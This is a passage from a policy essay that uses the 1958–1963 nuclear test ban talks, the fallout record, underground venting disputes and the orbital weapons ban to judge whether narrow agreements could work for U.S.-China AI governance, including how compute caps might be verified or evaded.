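The proponents think Moscow signed in 1963 because the narrower scope left out the hardest subject, but it might have wanted an agreement by then for other reasons. The record of the talks can show which demands each side gave up, and when. Drawing on more recent experience, Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. Since they name these conditions together, their finding does not show how much narrow scope achieves by itself.

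MIRI's objection would be somewhat weaker if the accords restrained governments. Evidence of restraint would be tests, weapons or naval manoeuvres that a government had wanted and then gave up. If the superpowers only moved their tests elsewhere or renounced weapons they had no plans to build, a shallow AI agreement could easily achieve just as little.

A third disagreement is whether a rule can hold without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests it cannot, but the test ban worked without inspectors by leaving out underground tests. The answer may depend on how much outsiders can detect for themselves. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that inspection can undermine its own political support. A state that fears espionage limits access, the remaining doubt lets opponents of the agreement demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. AI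 tools could speed up this cycle, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data.

R Street, Ruhl and MIRI all see some use for a direct line, but yearly meetings and successful test messages are weak evidence that such contacts work in a crisis. A better measure is whether leaders used a channel when they were frightened or angry, whether anyone answered, and whether either side then changed course.

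The last question is whether an AI rule can be written so that other countries can see when a state breaks it. R Street and Dodge and Hochberg say no, while MIRI tries to base such a rule on chips and computing power. Daley takes a middle position. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing it, but some models now gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, which requires no new training run. Trials could test the chance of detection by having one team try to hide a forbidden run and another try to find it before the model is finished.

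## Did a smaller treaty bring the Soviet Union in? The test ban talks of 1958–1963

In April 1959 the United States offered the Soviet Union a test ban that postponed the question of underground explosions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused that offer and two similar ones before he agreed to such a ban in July 1963. His refusals are hard to reconcile with the argument that rivals sign once a proposal drops the demands they most dislike. By 1962, at the latest, the West had proposed a treaty that required no inspectors on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev still refused it.

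*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American documents on the talks. These and a few other records are enough to trace what each side gave up and when. Nearly all come from American files, so Soviet motives remain partly guesswork.

### The experts and the moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and protests against testing spread worldwide. President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers that year that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

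At the end of March 1958, Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. Khrushchev also asked the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, for his support (Khrushchev, 1958, *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*). State Department officials suspected that Moscow also saw a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

Before deciding on a halt, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, got Khrushchev to agree to a meeting of scientists. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and studied four ways of detecting a test: collecting debris from the air, listening for the sound wave, picking up the electromagnetic pulse and recording tremors in the ground. The experts concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force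 of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor warranted an on-site inspection.

Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. All three countries hurried through some last tests before the moratorium, which held for nearly three years. *Working with the Adversary*, a 2023 study by the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure.

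The testing moratorium covered every kind of test and had no inspections. In April 1961 the director of the CIA told President John F. Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence noticed a small Soviet test. Generals and weapons scientists in both countries wanted to resume testing, and by early August Kennedy thought the United States should do so fairly soon. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days and atmospheric tests the next spring. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons.

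### Bombs, earthquakes and spies

A bomb set off in the open air produces debris, sound and a flash. Deep underground, the rock contains most of this, and a distant station may record only a tremor. Small earthquakes also cause tremors, so analysts could not always tell whether a station had detected a test or an earthquake. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

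After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that the Geneva experts had underestimated both the number of small earthquakes and the difficulty of telling them from bombs. The Soviet delegation called the new figures a diversion and refused to discuss them. It was right to doubt them, because the analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

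Another difficulty, raised by the RAND scientist Albert Latter, was that a bomb exploded inside a very large cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. A panel of scientists estimated that hiding a 10-kiloton test this way would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. They thought this impractical but found no fault in the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that, in principle, a big enough hole could make a 100-kiloton bomb look like a half-kiloton one. By the inflated estimates of the time, the Soviet Union had about 1,700 natural tremors of that size a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

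His officials wanted enough inspections to deter cheating, though they did not expect to catch every violation. By 1960 they had settled on visiting 20 percent of the unidentified tremors above a certain strength, or about 20 a year, which implies roughly 100 such tremors annually. If inspectors chose among them at random, the chance of visiting the site of at least one of five secret tests would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. With three visits a year, it would be about 14 percent. Intelligence could improve the choice of sites, but an inspector at the right site might still find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought the chance of a successful inspection was "very small".

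Moscow at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev took up Macmillan's idea of a fixed number of inspections a year, and in July 1960 the Soviets offered three without a veto. In 1961 Kennedy's government reduced the American demand to between 12 and 20, depending on the number of suspicious tremors. Late that year Moscow withdrew its offer of three.

The United States later lowered its figure to between eight and ten inspections. By 1962 a research programme called Vela had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than analysts had assumed, so fewer inspections could give the same chance of catching a secret test. In December Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, and said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy was willing to accept six or even five, but Khrushchev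 told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he "would add not a single one".

The two sides then differed by two or three inspection visits a year, but Khrushchev's main objection was to having inspectors at all. He said that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. In his memoirs he explained that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of spying had some basis. Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, and in 1962 the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who was passing military secrets to the West.

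Khrushchev was willing to accept foreign inspectors in some places. In July 1963 he offered to let them watch railway junctions, ports and airfields in agreed zones, to guard against a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could do the same in the West. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, asked about missile bases, Khrushchev refused to include them.

### The partial bans on offer

Five proposals between 1959 and 1963 would have banned some tests outright and treated underground ones differently.

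| Date | Proposed by | Tests banned | Underground tests | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States, with British support | In the atmosphere, up to 50 km | Left to further talks | Moscow refused |
| September 1961 | United States and Britain | In the atmosphere | Allowed | Moscow refused |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | Halted indefinitely, without inspection | Washington and London refused |
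| August 1962 | United States and Britain | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | Allowed | Moscow refused |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | Allowed | Washington and London agreed |

Eisenhower (1959), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, proposed an atmospheric ban as a first phase that would avoid "automatic on-site inspection". He still wanted a simplified international control system, so Khrushchev could have refused because of its foreign posts alone. Eisenhower repeated the proposal in May, without success.

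In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961) asked Khrushchev to stop atmospheric tests at once, two days after he resumed them. They were prepared to rely on each country's own sensors to detect violations. According to an American chronology in an online archive run by ICAAD, Khrushchev called this a "dishonest deal" because the West was ready to improve its weapons through underground tests and his country was not. He also complained that NATO would share the results of French tests, and said a test ban could come only with disarmament.

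In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban that covered the same three environments as the final treaty and required no inspection. The two sides still differed over underground tests, because the Soviet Union also asked the West to stop these indefinitely with no means of checking that the Soviets had stopped too.

In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties: a complete test ban with inspections and, as a fallback, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Spectator (1962) noted that the fallback did not include international monitoring. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, still rejected it, arguing that it would legalise underground tests.

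Eleven months later, the Soviets accepted that draft except for two clauses, one allowing peaceful explosions and one on withdrawal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department digest of the records. The Americans gave up the first clause to keep a version of the second. The treaty's scope and means of verification had hardly changed since August 1962, so neither can explain why Khrushchev changed his mind.

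The disadvantage Khrushchev had identified in 1961 was still real when he accepted it two years later. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. In July 1963 the American military still expected an early lead in underground testing because it had more experience.

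### Ten days in Moscow

Khrushchev announced the change in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963. He called for a ban in the three environments and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham reached Moscow two weeks later with instructions to try for a complete ban first.

That attempt was soon over. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev would not accept a single inspection, not even the two or three he had offered before. Khrushchev would still allow "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that record tremors, but American scientists did not think these were enough. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared him to a cat who promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev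 replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Both sides agreed to work on the smaller treaty and initialled it on 25 July, but keeping other issues out of it took some effort. Khrushchev raised a freeze on military budgets and limits on forces in the two Germanys, and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, kept returning to the non-aggression pact. Washington disliked the pact because it might imply acceptance of a divided Germany and would split NATO. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records Gromyko's hint that how hopeful the official communiqués sounded would depend on progress on the pact. In the end he agreed not to make the pact a condition, and the two sides dealt with it in the final communiqué.

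Kennedy also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and had told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might act with Washington against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where it was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa.

France also took no part in the talks. The first Soviet draft named it as a party, but Harriman and Hailsham said they could not commit an absent government. Khrushchev dropped the reference and reserved the right to raise it again. Kennedy then hinted to President Charles de Gaulle that American help could make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle refused, saying that such help would come with conditions "incompatible with sovereignty". China attacked the treaty as a deal between superpowers and tested its first bomb in October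 1964.

China and France, the two absent powers, also affected the withdrawal clause. Harriman's draft let a party withdraw because of nuclear explosions, which Washington took to mean Chinese tests and Moscow took to mean French ones. Gromyko rejected the word "explosions," perhaps because it would suggest that Washington was pressing him to deal with China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. That satisfied the White House, which needed an exit clause to win over the Senate.

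### What had changed by the summer of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably made both Kennedy and Khrushchev want an arms control agreement more, but it cannot by itself explain why Khrushchev chose a limited test ban eight months later. Both men wrote of a new effort at arms control as the crisis ended. Khrushchev then offered inspections for a complete ban, and Burr and Montford find that he rejected a limited one out of hand until late spring 1963. NZPA-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that his first reaction was discouraging when the American and British ambassadors brought him a new proposal in April.

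Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June came much closer in time to the change. In it he announced the Moscow talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, but by then the negotiators had already initialled the treaty. At their first meeting, Khrushchev had called the speech wise and courageous but complained that no deeds had followed. The speech also named a complete ban as the goal, and the three leaders had already arranged the talks in secret letters. The speech may have persuaded Khrushchev that Kennedy was serious, but it did not offer him a narrower treaty than he had already refused.

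Harriman thought the main reason was China. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks quotes a telegram of 18 July in which he wrote that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his battle with the Chinese communists. If most of the world signed and China refused, Beijing would be isolated on an issue that mattered a great deal to poorer countries. The timing fits, because a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month for talks that went very badly. Gromyko's wife also told the American ambassador that the treaty would help call China to account when it tested a bomb. But Harriman said he was only beginning to piece together a theory. Khrushchev refused to discuss China, which is weak evidence either way, since he would hardly have admitted such a motive to an American.

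A quarrel with China might also explain why Khrushchev settled for the smaller treaty. If he wanted a treaty that many countries would sign soon, he could not wait for another argument about inspectors. This is an inference, but if it is right, the treaty's narrow scope played a part in his decision without being the cause.

Fear of a West German bomb is harder to connect to the 1963 treaty. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) reports that McNamara told Kennedy an atmospheric ban would do less than a complete one to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders also worried throughout the talks about a West German bomb and about an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would take part. If West Germany had been Khrushchev's chief concern, he would have had as much reason to sign in 1962.

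Public alarm over fallout began even earlier, so it cannot explain the treaty's date. It does help explain why the negotiators exempted underground tests, which spread little fallout. Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would satisfy people that nobody was contaminating the air any further. Adamskii, a physicist at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory, recalled that he and his colleagues worried about the medical effects of fallout and tried to persuade Soviet leaders to accept such a treaty.

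Khrushchev himself gave another reason when he told Harriman that there had been enough tests and that they provided an adequate basis for building more weapons. In 1961 he had feared falling behind, but since then his scientists had carried out their largest series of explosions. He also said that he had enough missiles and planned to spend more on fertiliser and other chemicals. He was arguing for his non-aggression pact at the time and had reason to play down what the test ban would achieve. Still, his claim about having tested enough directly addresses the objection he had raised in 1961, and the American military agreed that the Soviets were by then ahead in very large bombs.

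When the CIA briefed the US military at the end of July, it gave several Soviet motives: China, the spread of nuclear weapons, and calmer relations in Europe that would allow defence cuts. The quarrel with China and the completed tests fit the timing best, but American files cannot show how much weight Khrushchev gave to either.

### Necessary, perhaps, but not sufficient

A sufficient condition brings about a result by itself. Narrow scope plainly did not, or Khrushchev would have signed in August 1962.

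The case that narrow scope was necessary for an agreement is much stronger. By July 1963 Khrushchev would not accept even one inspection. Kennedy's government would not sign a complete ban without inspections, and conservatives in the Senate thought even its existing demands too weak. The two sides could therefore sign a treaty that summer only if it left out underground tests. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise between three inspections and five would have saved the complete ban, since other disputes remained.

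The claim is weaker for earlier years. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests too, but only those above about 20 kilotons, which seismographs could reliably detect. Moscow accepted on condition that everyone also halt smaller tests during a joint research programme. Eisenhower agreed to a halt of one year. The two sides left the number of inspections and the length of the halt for a May summit in Paris, which collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. They might have failed to agree anyway, but only those two issues separated them from a treaty with a wider scope than the one they signed in 1963.

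For AI, this supports a more modest version of the proponents' first two premises. Leaving out anything that would require foreign inspectors can make an agreement possible, but a rival may still refuse it for years because of a quarrel with someone else or because it wants to catch up first. A refused draft can still speed a later agreement. The negotiators needed only ten days in 1963 partly because they had a text from the year before. ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, likewise attributes the quick result to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

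### What the Joint Chiefs wanted in return

The narrower treaty did not automatically win over the American military either. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, could probably have defeated it in the Senate. The Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* records their opinion on the day after the Moscow talks opened. They preferred a limited ban to a complete one, partly because it needed no on-site inspection, but they still called it "militarily disadvantageous" and said only overriding non-military reasons could justify it.

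By 12 August they had found such reasons. The Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* sets out four tests that they applied:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important lead in nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
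- The United States must be able to withdraw without complications or undue delay.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two tests, it had to bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did not meet the Joint Chiefs' first condition. They believed that the Soviets led in very large bombs and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. They were less worried about cheating, since they thought secret progress would barely affect the overall balance, and they accepted the three months' notice for withdrawal. Their support therefore depended on the fourth condition. They wrote that a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing would be "a major political achievement", and that a treaty with many members could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet quarrel with China, which may have led Khrushchev to sign, therefore also helped persuade the Chiefs.

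The Chiefs also asked for four safeguards. The government would have to run a large and continuing programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and improve its detection of foreign ones. Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser who was at the Moscow talks, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price". The readiness programme alone kept ships, aircraft and staff on hand until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total. The first safeguard was possible only because the treaty did not ban underground tests, so Kennedy could promise the military that testing would continue.

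## What the test ban stopped and what it left running

After signing the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union never again exploded a nuclear weapon in the air, in space or under water. They kept testing underground, and about two-thirds of their nuclear tests took place after 1963. The counts below come from *The Nuclear Testing Tally* by the Arms Control Association. The split by period comes from subtraction, and the American column leaves out 24 joint tests with Britain.

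| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere, in space or under water, through 1963 | 215 | 219 |
| In the same environments, after 1963 | 0 | 0 |
| Underground, through 1963 | 132 | 2 |
| Underground, after 1963 | 683 | 494 |
| Total | 1,030 | 715 |

The United States had begun moving its tests underground before the treaty. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground explosions by then, which supports Khrushchev's 1961 complaint that the West was ready for such tests and his own country was not. From 1964 to 1990, the Soviet Union averaged about 18 underground explosions a year.

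### Smaller bombs, and plenty of them

Counting explosions understates the treaty's effect, because the tests that followed it were much smaller on average. Norris and Cochran estimate in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* that Soviet tests totaled 285 megatons, 220 of them in 1961 and 1962. After 1963 the Soviets and the Americans each set off 38 megatons. The 69 percent of Soviet tests that came after the treaty therefore accounted for only 13 percent of the total Soviet explosive power.

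In practice the treaty ended the testing of very large bombs, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Moscow was ahead. The largest American underground test, on an Alaskan island in 1971, yielded just under five megatons, about a tenth as much as the biggest Soviet bomb of 1961. Moscow probably lost little by giving up such tests, since it never deployed its 50-megaton bomb.

Work on smaller weapons continued. Nearly two-thirds of all Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, which suggests to Norris and Cochran that many were trials of a hydrogen bomb's first stage, the part that sets off the rest. The Alaskan test tried out a warhead for an American missile defence system. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms, because it made underground tests "a routine event". The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty did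 little to limit the arms race but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

The Soviets also found civilian uses for underground nuclear explosions. Between 1965 and 1988 they set off 124 of them, mostly to hollow out caverns or to study the earth's crust. They fired one in a Ukrainian coal mine to clear it of methane, but the gas soon came back.

The treaty still restrained the American military. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Four months later they accepted a ban on testing in three of those environments, though the safeguards they obtained in return made the ban easier to bear.

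### Fallout in the air, in food and in people

A large explosion throws radioactive debris into the stratosphere, where it stays for a little over a year on average before coming down. Fallout therefore peaked in 1963, after the superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere. According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a study by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the average person received 0.11 millisieverts from fallout that year, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The committee had earlier estimated that the fallout dose fell to little more than a tenth of its peak by 1979, and by the 1990s it was below 0.006 millisieverts. An American network measured strontium-90, one of the longest-lived products of a nuclear explosion, in surface air until 1983, after which there was too little for its methods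 to detect.

Food took longer to recover than air. In the first year, most contamination comes from fallout that lands directly on crops. People then eat stored food from that harvest, and plants take up strontium through their roots for decades afterwards. Strontium in the ground peaked between 1967 and 1972, and from 1967 strontium-90 was the main source of fallout radiation in food.

The treaty was not the only reason fallout fell. The superpowers had just finished their largest series of tests, so fallout would have dropped for a while anyway. The treaty prevented the next series, but nobody knows how large that would have been.

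France and China never joined the test ban. France carried out 41 atmospheric tests in Polynesia from 1966 until it stopped testing in the air in 1974, and China continued until 1980. From 1968 Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere, though the total was much smaller than before. American protests did not stop the tests. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 2. August 2013* (2013), which reprints a summary of declassified American documents, describes a complaint to Beijing in 1976. A Chinese diplomat replied that Washington "had no credentials" to object because it had held such tests itself.

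Estimates of deaths from fallout vary widely. Burr and Montford report that a 2001 study by two US government health agencies tentatively put American cancer deaths at more than 11,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates at least two million cancer deaths worldwide over time, plus a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) reported the combined toll as at least four million. At the low end, *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 thyroid cancer patients with 555 other people and found no clear link between the disease and their radiation dose. Under its models, French tests accounted for 2.3 percent of the islanders' lifetime risk of the disease.

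The global numbers are so uncertain because nobody can identify the individual victims. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* cites an estimated collective dose, or the sum of everyone's doses, of 30 million person-sieverts, 50 times the figure for the Chernobyl accident. Two million deaths from that total would mean one for every 15 person-sieverts. Such a calculation assumes that tiny doses cause cancer in proportion to larger ones, which scientists still dispute. Averages also hide the few people who received far more. Researchers estimated thyroid doses for about 3,500 people near the Nevada test site. Five had more than 30 times the average dose, and all five had drunk milk from a family goat.

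These estimates cover only the tests that governments held. Estimating how many lives the treaty saved would require guessing how many more bombs the superpowers would have exploded in the air without it. It probably saved many, since even a modest series of large tests would have exposed most of the world's population to fallout.

### When underground tests leaked

Underground explosions sometimes leak radioactive gas or dust, which is called venting. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes the treaty's ban on underground tests that cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. The clause sets no minimum amount, so on a literal reading, any trace that a foreign monitoring station can tie to the test is a breach.

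Underground tests by both superpowers leaked radioactive material. On 18 December 1970, an American test called Baneberry opened a crack 315 feet long in the Nevada desert and sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), 86 workers had to be decontaminated. Canada detected debris that it thought probably came from the test. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, Keeny told the head of the US arms control agency that the Canadians had raised the matter quietly and did not regard it as a violation. The Soviets also complained, but did not claim to have detected anything. The United States suspended testing in Nevada while it investigated the cause.

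The two superpowers mostly dealt with each other's radioactive leaks in private. In December 1975, American officials gave the Soviet embassy a note about debris from three recent tests, according to *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*. The note called the new leaks "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty and mentioned 19 earlier Soviet explosions that Washington had raised since 1963. Moscow replied the following April, denying any violation and saying that Soviet monitors had detected radioactive products from two American tests that winter. *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* records this reply and the Americans' remark that their own note had not directly accused Moscow of a violation.

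Another State Department document calls this a "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". Washington cared about it more than Moscow did, because publicity would have encouraged criticism of nuclear testing in general. The understanding was never complete. In January 1965, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that a Soviet explosion had vented and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The explosion's date and place match those of the first Soviet civilian explosion, a 140-kiloton blast that dug a reservoir. By 1987 Washington was openly calling such leaks violations, as the newspaper report *Soviet N-test attacked* shows.

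Keeping quiet about leaks of fallout probably helped the treaty survive more than 20 apparent Soviet breaches in its first 12 years. This was easy because the leaks were accidents that gave neither side a military advantage, and each government had some of its own to explain. A deliberate test in the atmosphere would have been much harder to overlook. But the silence also kept the public from learning what both governments knew about fallout from tests that were supposed to contain it.

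### First step or safety valve?

Supporters of the treaty saw it as a first step towards a complete ban. According to the State Department's own history, it had little practical effect on weapon development but set an important precedent for later arms control. Critics argue that it relieved public pressure by removing the fallout that had frightened people, while leaving in place a testing programme that generals and weapons laboratories would fight to keep.

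Events under the next few presidents support the critics. Burr finds that Lyndon Johnson had little interest in a complete ban beyond its public relations value. The Pentagon opposed a complete ban because it would hinder the development of new weapons, such as missiles that carry several warheads to separate targets. In 1966 the head of the US arms control agency tried instead to limit the size of underground tests. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that this would hamper its programme, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the idea had only "popgun" importance.

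Richard Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, mainly because he wanted a treaty for his summit with Leonid Brezhnev. The two governments negotiated it in a hurry and capped tests at 150 kilotons. Most Soviet tests were already below 20 kilotons, so most testing could continue as before. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stuck in the Senate under Ronald Reagan, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It entered into force only in 1990. AI proposals that cite the treaty as a precedent for a numerical limit should mention that its cap was too high to restrict most tests.

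Jimmy Carter came closer to a complete ban. In talks that began in October 1977, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on seismic stations and even on-site inspections, according to an FAS chronology. Khrushchev had offered Kennedy at most two or three inspections a year. But the talks stopped in 1980 without a treaty, after relations with Moscow had collapsed and the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories had resisted a ban. Carter's policy was also inconsistent. In January 1979 he secretly offered to help China with its underground tests, which State Department officials worried would undermine support for the ban.

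The superpowers stopped testing underground as the Cold War ended, with the last Soviet test in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 test ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds required. Opponents again raised the difficulty of verification, and the laboratories gave the treaty lukewarm support at best. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

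The critics have not shown that a complete ban was achievable in the 1960s. Five years of public alarm about fallout had not produced one by 1963, and the testing moratorium had collapsed. Supporters have not shown that the partial ban led to the 1996 treaty either, since the end of the Cold War explains that treaty much better than a 33-year-old precedent does. Most likely, the partial ban made a complete one less urgent but was not what prevented it. Officials in the 1970s argued for a complete ban mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which probably worried ordinary voters less than strontium in their children's milk had.

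### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

Thirty years after Clinton signed it, the comprehensive treaty is still not in force, although Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, counted 179 ratifications in September 2026. The largest nuclear powers are instead restrained by a voluntary moratorium, which is now in doubt. In autumn 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that it already tests all the time without nuclear explosions.

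Experts quoted in Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would test too and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge. In July 2026, according to the state broadcaster RT, the Russian foreign ministry called American statements about possible tests an alarming signal.

The United States alleges that China is testing in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that should make such tests easier to detect. The suspected method is to muffle the explosion inside an underground cavity, a possibility that worried Eisenhower in 1959. If either country resumed underground tests, it would not violate the 1963 treaty unless debris crossed a border.

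### Where the activity goes

When a narrow rule makes something harder to get, people who still want it will look for another way to get it. The superpowers wanted better warheads, and the test ban left them a way to develop those. The same could happen with an AI agreement that capped only training compute. A company could train a model just below the cap and then make it more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, a workaround Daley has also noted.

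Shifting computation from training to use would be a worse outcome than the shift to underground testing after 1963. Testing underground kept most of the fallout out of the air, so the public got much of what it had wanted from the treaty. A company that shifted its computation would still have the dangerous ability that a catastrophe-only agreement is meant to prevent. The test ban did at least require that debris from underground tests stay within the testing country's borders. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on what a model can do once it is running, however little computation went into training it.

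## Was the ban on orbital weapons easy because nobody wanted them?

Unlike the test ban, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did not make either superpower stop anything it was doing. Neither had put such a weapon in orbit, and American experts had long thought doing so was a bad idea. Critics of narrow agreements could fairly say the rivals gave up something they did not want, although some American officers did want orbital weapons and the Soviet Union built a missile that came close to being one. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites.

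### A ban without inspectors

In the early 1960s the American and Soviet governments both said they favoured keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, but only as part of general and complete disarmament. In spring 1962 Canada's foreign minister surprised American negotiators in Geneva by proposing a separate ban. According to Buono's history of American space policy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), Kennedy put the question to a new interagency committee, which advised him to oppose the idea because it did not provide for inspections.

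Yet the Pentagon did not want anyone inspecting American spacecraft either. Porteous (2025) reports in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that defence officials feared for their new spy satellites, which were so secret that the government did not acknowledge the agency that ran them. The committee also doubted that the available technology could find a small warhead.

In July 1962 Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", or whether it could rely on its own sensors instead. He wrote that a ban that only declared each side's intentions "might be in our interest" if nothing better was available. In October he chose that kind of ban over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Moscow still refused. When an American official raised the ban during the Cuban missile crisis, Gromyko answered that the United States would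 also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

Eleven months later the Soviets dropped that condition, perhaps partly because of a private conversation. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department specialist on the Soviet Union, was the committee's executive secretary, a job he describes in an oral history, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998). According to Porteous, the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff in September 1963 that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection, and Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on any. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready for a ban.

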